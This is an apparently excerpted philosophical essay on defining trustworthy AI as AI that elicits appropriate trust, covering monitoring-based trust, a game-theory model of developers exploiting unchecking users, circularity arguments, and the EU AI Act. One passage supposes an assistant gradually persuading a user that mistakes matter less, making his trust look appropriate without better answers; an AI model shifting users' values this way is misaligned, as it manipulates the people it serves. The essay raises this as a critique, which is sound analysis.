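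His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Like his colleagues, Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. But he takes far longer, because he compares the system's documentation with the latest research, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and asks an engineer to build him a special interface. Bob relies on the system as appropriately as his colleagues do, but he trusts it less.

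In Ferrario's account, which draws on a mathematical model by Loi and colleagues, trust depends on monitoring and also rises with the user's expected gain, after allowing for possible losses. The expected gain depends on how confident the user is that the system will succeed. In the 100-question example, Ana and Carl both accept the easy answers without checking them, but Carl trusts those answers more because he expects to gain 0.7 points from each, while Ana expects 0.1. Confidence is especially important when someone else decides how much checking to do. If Bob's hospital requires certain checks, he can't reduce them, but his trust can still grow as he becomes more confident in the system.

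Ferrario thinks people want their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. Appropriate reliance means using the system's correct outputs and rejecting its incorrect ones. Efficient reliance does this without wasting time or effort. Reliance is calibrated when it is based on a correct assessment of the system's capabilities. Calibration can take effort at first. Bob's special interface gives him more to monitor, which lowers his trust for a while, but what he learns from it may later justify checking less. Even then he will sometimes follow a wrong answer, because good systems still make mistakes.

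This approach asks how much a user should check a system, given its merits, which is more practical than asking how strongly the user should feel. Checking is also easier to observe than an attitude. Ferrario acknowledges, though, that the account still needs to better explain how users form their confidence, and that nobody has systematically tested the mathematical framework.

Low monitoring is also ambiguous, since the tired doctor on the night shift checks little whatever she thinks of the tool. Asking about her confidence would help, but then the researcher needs to know her beliefs as well as her behaviour. *Data over dialogue* (2025) raises a more basic objection to an earlier account by Ferrario, Loi and Viganò. People may monitor someone less just because they can predict what that person will do, so reduced monitoring does not distinguish trust from mere reliance.

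### When developers respond to users' trust

The discussion so far assumes that a system's merits are fixed. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) study what happens when developers can make a product less safe because its users have stopped checking it. They also treat trust as reduced monitoring, and they use evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread through a population.

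In their model, users and developers meet for several rounds. A developer can offer a safe system, which costs more to make, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. Users have five strategies:

- Always adopt the system and never check it.
- Never adopt it.
- Check every round, and adopt only if the system was safe in the previous one.
- Check every round until the system has been safe several times in a row, then adopt it and check only occasionally.
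- Check every round until the system has been unsafe several times in a row, then refuse it and check only occasionally.

The fourth strategy represents trust, and the fifth represents distrust. If an occasional check contradicts a user's expectation, the user goes back to checking every round.

The main simulations run for ten rounds, and a safe system gives the user 4 points a round. After three safe rounds, trusting users check only a quarter of the time. If each check takes away 1 point, each user with a safe developer does best by never checking, which averages 4 points a round, compared with about 3.5 for trusting and 3 for always checking.

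The developer's payoffs show why this is dangerous. The developer gains 4 points a round when a user adopts the system and loses 0.5 by making it safe, while in several of the simulations the penalty for an unsafe system is only 0.1. A safe developer therefore earns 3.5 points a round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 on average from a user who checks and leaves after the first round. If every user either never checks or starts by checking, these figures imply that unsafe development earns more once about 89% of users never check, so a little more than one in ten users can protect the rest by checking.

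Bashir and colleagues found three stable long-run outcomes. In the first, developers make unsafe systems and nobody adopts them. In the second, people widely adopt unsafe systems. This outcome can last if the systems still bring users some net benefit and the penalties are too low. In the third, developers make safe systems and people widely adopt them.

The simulations' outcomes depended partly on the cost of checking. With the penalty at 0.1 and a low checking cost, developers soon became fully safe. When a check cost 0.5 points, the populations cycled. Users stopped checking safe developers, developers then cut corners, and users started checking again. When a check cost 1 point, most users at first adopted the systems without checking, developers took advantage of this, and adoption collapsed.

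Bashir and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learned by trial and error. Safe development survived higher checking costs in these simulations because some users kept experimenting with different strategies. With the standard settings, it still collapsed when a check cost 2 points, but when users and developers experimented ten times as often, 56% of developers remained safe at that cost.

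These results complicate the decision standard, because the best level of trust for one user may be harmful if everyone adopts it. Each user gains by leaving the checking to others. A system that leads every user to trust it exactly as much as it currently deserves could therefore remove the pressure that keeps it safe. The appropriate-trust definition is based on users' trust at a given time, so it has no obvious way to account for this effect.

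Stronger penalties are another solution. In the model, the safe outcome is stable when the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the cost of making a safe one, even if no user checks anything. Users' vigilance still affects whether the population reaches that outcome, and it matters most when penalties are weak. The model makes strong simplifications, including that all users have the same ability to check and that any user can meet any developer. Its results come from calculations and simulations rather than from real people using AI.

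### When there is no known right answer

All three standards assume that users and researchers have something to compare trust with. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol argue that for many real decisions they don't. They borrow decision theory's distinction between "small worlds", in which the options and possible outcomes are known, and "large worlds", in which some of them are unknown or unknowable. Decisions in control rooms were often fairly well defined, but researchers now apply trust calibration to medical diagnosis, policing, investment and personal advice from chatbots.

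Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes the path, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's claim about distance was appropriate, but that is little evidence that she decided well. She might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask an experienced hiker.

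Benk and Sokol identify three assumptions behind trust calibration. The first is that someone knows which outputs are correct. The second is that there is a stable reference point, although an AI system may change the beliefs, preferences or goals by which its user judges it. The third is that the decision is fixed, with known aims and options, so the user only has to decide whether to follow the advice. Benk and Sokol say that many experiments satisfy these assumptions by artificially simplifying open-ended problems.

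One reply is that trust calibration only needs a better formalisation. Guo and colleagues, for example, base a measure of reliance on statistical decision theory, which compares people's choices with the best possible choices given the available information. Benk and Sokol answer that such methods assume known values for each outcome, rational updating of beliefs and an optimal benchmark. These methods therefore work only after someone has settled what the decision is about. In the 100-question example, the hard part may be finding out that a wrong answer loses 2 points, after which the user can calculate the rest.

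Some of the three assumptions are more troublesome than others. A doctor rarely knows the right diagnosis when she reads an X-ray, but later tests may reveal it. Researchers can then find out how often the AI tool was right and whether her trust matched its record. The problem is much harder when nobody ever learns the right answer, or when there isn't one.

A defender of calibration can also argue that the hiker over-trusted the tool. It was good at measuring paths, but she treated its answer as advice about safety, which it wasn't giving. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacked functional specificity. On this view, a better tool would have made clear that it had compared only the distances. But this reply depends on someone knowing in advance that shelter mattered, and in a large world it may not have occurred to anyone.

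Changing goals are the hardest problem for the decision standard. Suppose the assistant gradually persuades Carl that mistakes matter less than he thought, and he now counts a wrong answer as a loss of half a point instead of 2. He starts to accept every answer. He earns 55 points by his new values, which makes his trust appropriate, but only 10 by his old values, which makes it over-trust. The calculation doesn't determine which values to use, and an assistant that could change its users' values could make their trust appropriate without improving its answers.

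Benk and Sokol consider trust calibration valuable for well-defined problems but object to using it for every kind of decision made with AI. They would like AI tools to help people work out their goals, options and ways of deciding, as well as recommend a choice. They also admit that it is hard to judge decisions by anything except their results, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. Their view implies that, under the appropriate-trust definition, a system may be trustworthy in some uses and have no clear status in others. The same chatbot might help one person check a sum and another decide whether to leave a marriage, and only the first use has an obvious standard for how much to trust it.

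## Is the definition circular?

Suppose a hospital manager wants to know whether the X-ray tool is trustworthy. Under the appropriate-trust definition, she should find out whether the tool's behaviour leads doctors to trust it to the appropriate degree, so she needs to know which degree is appropriate. A common answer, which Mehrotra and colleagues wrote as an equation, is the degree that matches the tool's trustworthiness. But to use that answer, she must already know how trustworthy the tool is, which is what she wanted to find out.

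Circular definitions can be harmless. Someone who already knows the word "big" can learn "large" from a dictionary that defines each word by the other. The manager has no such prior knowledge, and a circular definition is worse for her than leaving the question open.

### The circle in symbols

The derivation that follows is this text's own, not one from the literature. In the simplest case, a user either trusts a system or doesn't, and the system either is trustworthy or isn't. Let T mean "the user trusts the system" and W mean "the system is trustworthy". Assume too that the system's behaviour causes the user's trust or lack of it. Trust is appropriate when T and W are both true or both false, so the definition becomes:

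W if and only if (T if and only if W)

| | Suppose the system is trustworthy | Suppose it is not |
|---|---|---|
| **The user trusts it** | Her trust is appropriate, so the system is trustworthy. Consistent. | Her trust is inappropriate, so the system is not trustworthy. Consistent. |
| **The user does not trust it** | Her lack of trust is inappropriate, so the system is not trustworthy. Contradiction. | Her lack of trust is appropriate, so the system is trustworthy. Contradiction. |

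If the doctor trusts the tool, the manager can consistently call it either trustworthy or untrustworthy. If the doctor doesn't trust it, either verdict leads to a contradiction, much as calling "this sentence is false" true or false does.

Trust usually comes in degrees, so the yes-or-no version may seem unfair. Let T and W instead be numbers from 0 to 1. The gap between them, |T − W|, measures how far the user's trust is from appropriate, and a system is more trustworthy the smaller the gap:

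W = 1 − |T − W|

If T were at least as large as W, the gap would be T − W and the equation would reduce to T = 1. So whenever T is below 1, W must be the larger number. The gap is then W − T, which gives W = 1 − W + T, or:

W = (1 + T)/2

Trustworthiness now depends on trust alone. A tool that is right 95% of the time and one that is right half the time get the same score if doctors trust them equally. A tool that nobody trusts at all scores 0.5. A friendlier voice that raises doctors' trust also raises the tool's trustworthiness, although the definition was appealing partly because it discouraged such tricks.

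Over-trust also becomes impossible, because W is larger than T whenever a user's trust is less than complete. Suppose the doctor's trust is 0.6. The tool's trustworthiness is then 0.8, so she under-trusts it. If she raises her trust to 0.8, its trustworthiness rises to 0.9, and each further correction moves her closer to complete trust. At complete trust, the equation becomes W = W, which is true of any tool.

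A different formula would change these numbers. If we square the gap, a tool that nobody trusts scores about 0.62. But reliability can't affect the score in any formula that contains only T and W. Most people who recommend appropriate trust don't have such a formula in mind. They assume that something else determines how much trust a system merits, and they need to say what it is.

### Matching trust to reliability

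The simplest candidate is reliability. If R is how often the tool is right, the equation becomes W = 1 − |T − R|. We can measure R without knowing W, so the definition is no longer circular. A tool that is right 95% of the time scores 1 if the doctor's trust is 0.95, and 0.75 if her trust is 0.7.

However, a tool that is right 30% of the time also scores 1 if the doctor's trust is 0.3. The formula measures only how well the tool communicates its reliability, so an openly unreliable system can get the top score. One could prevent this by multiplying the score by R. With appropriate trust, the good tool would then score 0.95 and the poor one 0.3. This revised score is sensible, but it measures reliability plus good communication, and a developer could test for both without mentioning appropriate trust.

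The combination resembles Karen Jones's concept of rich trustworthiness. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* points out that sending reliable signals takes skill, because a person has to know the limits of her own competence and understand what others will count as a signal.

She may also do all this and still not be trusted because of stereotypes or prejudice. According to the paper, this is not her fault. If the same goes for machines, a tool that clearly shows how reliable it is isn't at fault when a prejudiced doctor refuses to trust it. Assessing the tool's signals then makes more sense than assessing the doctor's trust, but this moves further from the original definition.

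Reliability may also be too narrow a standard of merit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, trustworthiness is a kind of reliability, but it is not obvious what kind. A trustworthy person has to be competent and willing, and perhaps willing for particular reasons. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* criticises the sociologist Diego Gambetta's account, on which a person is trustworthy if they are likely enough to do something that benefits us, or at least doesn't harm us. Such a person might act out of fear, habit or vanity. The paper argues that people with such different motives have too little in common for anyone to explain their conduct or work out how to encourage it.

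This objection is weaker for machines, since engineers know a lot about making a tool more accurate, whether or not it has motives. But a tool can be accurate about pneumonia and still recommend too many costly scans. A defender could widen R to cover honesty, privacy and whatever else affects how much trust a system merits. The definition would then avoid circularity only if someone could state what belongs in R without using the word "trustworthy".

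### Trust that pays

Another way to avoid the circularity is to call trust appropriate when trusting has the best results, as under the decision standard. We can add up the results without first settling whether the system is trustworthy. But trust can have good results for reasons unrelated to the system's merit.

Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, imagines someone who needs a house-sitter for a weekend. They could ask a friend with a long record of responsibility, or a 16-year-old nephew with no record. They might choose the nephew in the hope that being relied on will make him more trustworthy. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust.

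Suppose the friend has a 95% chance of looking after the house properly and the nephew has a 60% chance. Success is worth 1 point and failure loses 2, so asking the friend yields 0.85 points on average and asking the nephew loses 0.2. Suppose also that the nephew would learn responsibility from succeeding, which is worth another 2 points. Asking him then yields 1 point on average (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2), which makes him the better choice. Trusting him is now appropriate by the payoff standard, even though he is no more likely to look after the house properly.

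The same thing could happen with the X-ray tool. If its maker offered the hospital a large discount on condition that doctors trusted the tool more, greater trust might have better results overall. By this standard, the tool would then merit more trust because of the discount.

Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. They usually discuss it in connection with fitting-attitude theories, which explain a value by the response it merits. On such a theory, a person is admirable because it is fitting to admire them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* adapts an example from Roger Crisp, in which an evil demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. You seem to have an excellent reason to value the mud, but it is still worthless. A theory that defines value by reasons for valuing must therefore exclude reasons like the demon's threat.

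Some philosophers reply that the threat is only a reason to *want* to value the mud, or to make yourself value it if you can. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, reaches a similar conclusion about trust. She discusses a drama-class exercise in which a student closes her eyes and falls backwards for her classmates to catch. If the student believes they will catch her, she trusts them fully. If she doubts it but falls anyway, perhaps to build trust within the group, she has only entrusted herself to them. The benefit to the group isn't evidence that anyone will catch her, so it can't support the belief that full trust requires. Hieronymi concludes that the more a person needs such reasons, the less she trusts.

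On this view, the relative has entrusted the nephew with the house without fully trusting him. Hieronymi supports the distinction by pointing out that people can fairly complain when others rely on them without confidence. Carter answers that the nephew could just as naturally thank his relative for trusting him despite the doubts.

Carter counts therapeutic trust as real trust with an aim of its own. Ordinary trust succeeds if the other person does what they were relied on to do. The kind of therapeutic trust in the nephew's case succeeds only if he does what he was relied on to do and his doing so builds trust. People can be good or bad at this kind of trusting. If a relative left the nephew in charge of a small cactus, it would probably survive, but the task is too easy to build much trust. If the task were far beyond him, he would probably fail.

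The payoff standard has a problem whether Hieronymi or Carter is right. On Hieronymi's view, the nephew's moral education is not a reason for full trust. Carter's view allows it to be part of what makes trust good, but then a person can trust well even though the other party is not yet trustworthy. A defender of the definition could count only the gains and losses from the job itself, which excludes the nephew's education and the maker's discount. The standard would then weigh the chance that the system will do the job against the harm if it doesn't, so the defender would have returned to reliability, adjusted for the stakes.

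Therapeutic trust involves a loop, since trusting people can make them more trustworthy. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* describes "hopeful" trust, in which the person who trusts gives someone a picture of themselves as competent and responsive that they may then live up to. Trust can also make people less trustworthy, as in the simulations where developers cut corners once users stopped checking. These loops are causal, so a researcher could measure the nephew's conduct, or the developer's product, before and after someone extended trust. The circle in the definition is different because it would remain even if trust never changed anyone's behaviour.

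### Accepting the circle

Some philosophers, including David Wiggins and Christine Tappolet, think that a fitting-attitude theory can be circular and still informative. Perhaps nobody can fully describe admiration and the admirable without mentioning one in describing the other, but we learn something about each from how they are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the view that circularity threatens theories of specific values less than theories of goodness in general. It lists being trustworthy among these specific values.

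*From Trust to Trustworthiness* directly compares trust with fear and shame. Fear is a fitting response to danger, shame to the shameful, and trust to the trustworthy. Trust can be fitting but unjustified, as when someone trusts a stranger for no good reason and the stranger happens to be trustworthy. It can also be justified but not fitting, as the nephew's may be.

A fitting-attitude theory of trustworthy AI would hold that a system is trustworthy if it is fitting to trust it. Unlike the appropriate-trust definition, this doesn't require users to respond correctly. Just as a person can be admirable even if nobody admires them, a tool could be trustworthy even if every doctor who used it trusted it too much. The theory supports the link between trustworthiness and merit, but not the claim that a system must lead its users to trust it appropriately.

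An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets two conditions for a fitting-attitude theory, one of which is that the attitude must not already contain the value the theory is meant to explain. For the political scientist Russell Hardin, to trust someone is to believe that they are trustworthy. If trust is that belief, defining the trustworthy as whatever it is fitting to trust is circular. Mehrotra and colleagues' equation has the same problem because it treats trust as a belief about trustworthiness. Defining trust as a willingness to depend avoids this problem, as does Hieronymi's account, in which the belief is that the other person will do a particular thing.

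The other condition is that the theory must separate the right kind of reason from the wrong kind. In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way argue that philosophers should take fittingness as basic instead of defining it by reasons. The demon's threat is a reason to value the mud, but it doesn't make the mud worth valuing, so it has no bearing on whether valuing the mud is fitting. Critics reply that they have no clear idea what fittingness is until someone explains it. The hospital manager could make the same complaint more urgently, because knowing that a tool is trustworthy when it is fitting to trust it doesn't tell her whether to buy this one.

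T. M. Scanlon proposed a "buck-passing" account, on which a thing's value is not itself a reason to respond to it in any way. The reasons come from the thing's *other* properties, and people who call it valuable mean only that it has properties of that kind. A trustworthy tool would likewise be one with other properties, such as accuracy and protection of patients' data, that make it fitting to trust. This would explain what the items on official lists of trustworthy features have in common, which the lists leave out. The manager could look for those properties, but she would have to check them one by one, and someone would have to decide which of them belonged on the list.

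Jones's account of ordinary trustworthiness gives an independent standard for when people merit trust. They must be competent and responsive to being counted on. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* defines counting on someone as building into your plans an expectation that will leave you worse off if it proves false. Neither requirement mentions appropriate trust, so explaining merit this way avoids circularity. There is no equally good account for machines, which can probably meet only the competence requirement.

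Simion and Kelp start by assuming that we should trust someone to do something when they are trustworthy with respect to doing it. The account of trustworthiness therefore comes before the account of appropriate trust. If the hospital had such an account of trustworthiness for X-ray tools, the manager could work out how much trust a tool merited before any doctor had used it, and then check separately whether the doctors trusted it that much.

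## Which systems does the definition put in the wrong class?

If a system's reliability determines how much trust in it is appropriate, the definition is not circular. It also gives definite answers, which we can compare with our own judgments about particular systems.

### A forecaster no better than a coin

Suppose a weather app serves a town where it rains on half of all days. Every evening the app predicts rain or no rain and is right half the time. Under each forecast, it displays a notice that a coin toss would be just as accurate. Users believe the notice and give each forecast a 50% chance of being right. Their trust matches the app's reliability, and the app's own behaviour produced the match, so the definition counts the app as trustworthy.

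A rival app is right 90% of the time, but its cautious makers claim only 80%. Users believe the claim, so they trust the app ten percentage points too little. On a strict reading of the definition, the rival is untrustworthy. If trustworthiness comes in degrees, the rival still ranks below the coin-like app, even though anyone planning a picnic would choose the rival.

A defender could accept this result, because the first app tells the truth about itself. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on misplaced trust and distrust, treats trust as a three-part relation in which someone trusts a person or system with regard to something. By this account, the app is trustworthy about its own record but not about rain. Similarly, we can trust a friend who admits he can't read maps to be honest without trusting him to navigate. The definition gives a single verdict, which here reflects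 only the app's honesty.

The same paper describes a charlatan who promises to cure cancer, and a patient who distrusts him because she knows he has no training. Her distrust is appropriate, but he is still untrustworthy. Similarly, a patient from an ethnic minority has good reason to distrust a diagnostic system if she knows that its developers trained it only on data from other populations. If the system itself displayed that warning, the appropriate-trust definition would class it as trustworthy because it led her to distrust it appropriately.

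An obvious repair is to require a minimum level of reliability, which would have to depend on how well people could do without the system and how much harm a mistake would cause. A program that picks promising drug candidates might be right only once in 20 attempts and still help chemists enormously, if they would be right once in 1,000 without it. An autopilot that landed safely 19 times in 20 would be far too dangerous to use. The weather app would fall below any sensible minimum, because its forecasts are no more accurate than a coin toss.

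The defender could instead require discrimination, meaning that users trust a system more when it is right than when it is wrong. The weather app would fail that test too, because its users can't tell its good days from its bad ones. But an X-ray tool that is right on 99 images in 100, and whose rare errors follow no pattern, would also fail. Its users would have no way to trust it more on the 99 images than on the other one, and this is hardly a reason to call the tool untrustworthy.

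Requiring a minimum level of reliability is therefore the better repair, but appropriate trust is then no longer enough to make a system trustworthy. The weather app now fails because it is so often wrong, which is the reason a supporter of the reliability definition would have given from the start. Appropriate trust still matters, because the repaired definition excludes systems that are reliable enough but that users misjudge, though it is not obvious that it should exclude them.

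### One model, two hospitals

Two hospitals buy the same diagnostic model, which is right in 90% of cases at both. Doctors at the first hospital try it for a month and come to trust it to be right about 90% of the time. Doctors at the second ignore it because another company's product failed badly there last year. Under the definition, the same model is trustworthy at the first hospital and untrustworthy at the second, even though it is equally accurate at both.

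A newspaper then reports that the model's maker has evaded taxes, and doctors at the first hospital lose confidence in the company and all its products. The model still diagnoses patients as well as before, but under the definition it is no longer trustworthy.

Prejudice can have the same effect. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of someone who believes in an antisemitic conspiracy theory and distrusts a good AI system because the head of the company is Jewish. The system fails the definition even though its behaviour didn't cause this distrust, because the definition requires the behaviour to generate appropriate trust and it hasn't done so.

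One response is that trustworthiness is always relative to someone. Bareis (2024), in *The trustification of AI*, quotes a standard scheme in which a thing is "trustworthy for person A" with regard to some performance. Many useful properties are relative in this way, such as whether a shoe fits. But the antisemite's opinion, unlike a shoe buyer's foot size, has nothing to do with what he needs, which in his case is a diagnostic tool that works. And a health service that wanted a single verdict on the model's trustworthiness would get up to 50 if it bought the model for 50 hospitals.

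### How much do users differ?

These cases matter more if users' reactions to chatbots vary a great deal. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that reactions do vary this much, and they sort the causes into layers, from the user's personality to the surrounding culture. They imagine a chatbot gently questioning two people's plans. Person A is young and at ease with AI, pays for the service, uses it for research and has had 800 exchanges with it. The people around her are optimistic about technology. Person B is older and lonely, has had 80 exchanges with a free companion chatbot, and has read a lot of alarming news about AI. Person A takes the chatbot's objection as a useful reality check and trusts it more, while Person B takes a similar objection as a cold rejection and trusts it less.

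The two people are hypothetical and differ in so many ways that nobody could tell which difference matters. Fabes and colleagues present a framework and no new data, but they cite a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people's initial trust in a chatbot predicted how dependent on it they became. They also report that large international surveys find only small and inconsistent differences between men's and women's trust in AI, so not every difference between people matters.

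Their framework gives the definition's defender a partial reply for chatbots that remember their users. Such a chatbot adapts to each person, so after hundreds of exchanges two people may no longer be using equivalent systems. Giving two verdicts on whether the chatbot is trustworthy is then less strange. This reply doesn't cover the diagnostic model, which works the same way for every doctor.

Designers could also cope with variation if users tended to err in the same direction, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than a human. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) reviews research on trust in AI in the public sector and compares two later studies, both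 from 2022. In the study by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, people who forecast geopolitical events and predicted whether offenders would reoffend gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from humans, including experts. Yalcin and colleagues found the opposite for courts. US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to submit a case to an algorithmic judge, although they accepted that it might be quicker and cheaper.

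People's trust seems to depend on the kind of task. In the study of judges, emotional complications in a case lowered trust in both human and algorithmic judges, but technical complications lowered it only for human judges. Aoki found that people in Japan had less initial trust in a government chatbot for questions about parenting than for questions about tax or sorting waste. Laux and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that people are generally averse to algorithms.

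These studies predate the widespread use of chatbots such as ChatGPT, so people's trust may have changed since. Still, if people trust algorithms too much on some tasks and too little on others, designers can't correct both errors with one adjustment. A more confident tone might help people who under-trust an algorithm's legal judgement but mislead those who already over-trust its forecasts.

### An average that fits nobody

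Users' average trust in a system can match its accuracy even when every user trusts it too much or too little. Suppose that a system is right 70% of the time, and that half its users trust it completely while the other half trust it at 40%. Their average trust is 70%, the same as the system's accuracy, but each user's trust is off by 30 percentage points.

The scoring rule from the earlier 100-question example (1 point for accepting a right answer, 0 for checking) shows how much these errors can lower the score.

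| Loss for accepting a wrong answer | Accepting pays if the chance of a right answer is above | Points for users who trust at 100% | Points for users who trust at 40% | Points for a user who trusts at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 points | 75% | −20 | 0 | 0 |

The sceptical half miss out on 40 points when the penalty for mistakes is small. When the penalty is large, the other half end up 20 points worse off than if they had checked everything. Anyone who looked only at average trust would miss both problems.

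The arithmetic is easy to fix by averaging the size of each user's error, which gives 30 points here instead of 0. Someone must then decide how far users' trust may be from the right level, and how many users may exceed that limit. Any such limits will be a little arbitrary, as exam pass marks are. A more serious problem is that the measure still mixes the system's faults with its users'. A few prejudiced doctors could raise the average error as much as a misleading display would.

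### The reasonable user

Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have acted or understood something. The definition could use the same standard, so that a system is trustworthy if its behaviour would lead a reasonable user to trust it as much as its reliability merits. The antisemite's opinion would then no longer count, and neither would the second hospital's if it is unreasonable to reject a product because a different company's product failed.

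News stories are harder to exclude. If a respected newspaper wrongly reports that the diagnostic model misses a third of tumours, a reasonable doctor will trust it less, and the model will fail the test until the paper prints a correction. The defender could say that a reasonable user looks only at the system's behaviour, but a doctor who ignored a report like that would be reckless.

Reasonable people can also disagree because their experiences differ. Laux and colleagues cite the philosopher Naomi Scheman, who argues that people from groups with a history of discrimination may reasonably distrust credentials that others accept. A patient from a community that doctors have mistreated might doubt the hospital's assurances about its new model, while her neighbour believes them. If the model is equally accurate for both, the patient under-trusts it and her neighbour doesn't, though both are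 reasonable.

We could remove these disagreements by imagining a user who knows everything about how the model performs, since all such users would reach the same verdict. But the definition was appealing because it took account of real doctors. If we used an ideal user instead, a model would pass as long as that user could spot its weaknesses, even if every real doctor missed them.

A compromise is to ask about the users a developer should expect. The EU AI Act already takes this approach to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in areas such as credit and policing. Article 9, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect users to have, the setting in which the system is likely to be used, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A developer who knows that tired doctors tend to accept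 every answer could not excuse an X-ray tool by saying that a reasonable doctor would have checked.

This is a better standard than the ideal user, because it counts predictable mistakes against the system and ignores very unusual ones. However, the effects of prejudice and false rumours can be predictable too, so a good model could fail because of them.

### People who never use the system

A bank's loan officers use a scoring tool to predict which applicants will repay. Of 1,000 applicants, 800 live in the north of the city and 200 in the south. The tool is right about 760 of the northerners (95%) and 160 of the southerners (80%). The officers know both accuracy rates and trust the tool's scores accordingly, so their trust is appropriate even if we judge it separately for each group.

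Suppose all 40 of the tool's errors in the south are refusals of people who would have repaid. The bank loses a little profit on each, while the applicants may lose the chance of a home. The tool does what the officers want, so they have no reason to trust it less, and it is trustworthy by the definition.

The problem comes from the idea of trust itself. On Lee and See's account, users trust a machine to help achieve their own goals, so harm to others matters only if the user cares about it. A fraudster could trust a voice-cloning program to exactly the right degree, and the definition would then class the program as trustworthy.

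EU lawmakers had similar harms in mind. The AI Act's introductory text says that credit scores determine people's access to housing, electricity and telecommunications, and that scoring systems may perpetuate discrimination. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page warns of a "significant degree of power imbalance" in policing, since the use of AI may lead to surveillance or arrest. Laux and colleagues cite a Dutch public system that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods and a Danish one that profiled families to find vulnerable children, both of which provoked wide criticism and were shut down.

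The definition can explain some of these cases as over-trust. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Police who patrol one district more heavily will record more offences there, which makes the software that sent them look accurate. If users trust such a system based on its record, they may trust it more than it merits. But this explanation works only when the tool is less accurate than it seems, so it doesn't cover the loan officers, who have the right figures.

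Even if the definition counted everyone the system affects as a user, so that the applicants' trust had to be appropriate too, it wouldn't protect them. A southern applicant who knows the tool's record can trust it as little as it deserves, and it will still refuse her loan. Because the tool is openly bad, it meets the definition, just as the coin-like weather app does. Low trust is useful to someone who can go elsewhere, but as Laux and colleagues point out, citizens often have no choice about using a public service.

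The defender could instead say that a tool merits less trust if it treats others unfairly, as it might if it leaked patients' records. The loan officers would then be trusting the tool too much, so the definition would class it as untrustworthy. But appropriate trust would no longer depend only on reliability, and it is odd to say the officers trust the tool too much when they are right about everything they use it for.

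It would be clearer to add a separate condition that any harm to other people must be acceptable. The tool could then be untrustworthy even if the officers' trust in it was appropriate. But someone has to decide what is acceptable, and Laux and colleagues have criticised how the EU decides this.

### Acceptable risk in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 both to encourage people to use AI and to control the risks. Laux and colleagues argue that the proposal treated "trustworthy" as if it meant "having acceptable risks". The Commission proposed to ban uses whose risks it considered unacceptable and to make developers of high-risk systems reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level. It presented checks before sale as the way to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

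Laux and colleagues object partly to who would make these judgements. Developers would make most of them, and for many high-risk systems they could choose between checking their own work and hiring an outside assessor. An assessor who depends on fees from developers has a reason to please them.

They also think the two words have different uses. "Trustworthy" is a standard for judging whether people's trust is well placed. If the law applies the word to any system whose risks experts accept, it blurs the difference between deserving trust and having official approval. In their view, a system and the institution that uses it have to keep earning trust through continuing checks, communication and accountability, so no one can establish that they are trustworthy once and for all before the system goes on sale. They warn that reassurance can also raise trust without improving anything. For example,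 people may trust a decision more because a human is involved, even if that person has almost no influence on the result.

Their argument concerns public institutions, so applying it to a private lender goes beyond their evidence. That evidence is also thin. They began with 541 papers and found only nine empirical studies that closely fitted their question, none of which had participants from the EU.

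The law has changed since they wrote, but Article 9 still requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable", the phrase they criticised, in a sentence that doesn't specify who judges. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes that the final Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting an explicit goal for human trust.

The charge of conflation seems too strong for the EU AI Act as a whole. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (2024) argues that the Act uses risk to assign "proxies of trustworthiness", such as the CE mark that shows a product meets EU rules. A proxy is only evidence of trustworthiness, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Article 9 also requires developers to manage risk throughout a system's life, which fits the view that trustworthiness needs continuing work. The complaint that developers assess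 their own products is harder to answer, because a certificate is weak evidence if the company that benefits from it also did the checking.

Laux and colleagues also observed that the proposal gave no defined role to the people about whom AI systems make decisions. The final Act gives them a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, if a decision relied on one of the listed high-risk systems and has legal or similarly significant effects, someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can require the organisation that made it to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's part in it. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, public authorities and lenders that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. The refused applicant could therefore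 find out why the bank turned her down, but neither rule gives her a say in how much risk is acceptable.

She will also have to wait for some of this protection. The National Law Review reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The Act's ban on predictive policing is narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, it covers predictions that a particular person will commit a crime only if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Other systems that make such predictions count as high-risk, and police may use them if they meet the requirements. The European Commission's examples also distinguish software that predicts which people will offend from software that assesses places.

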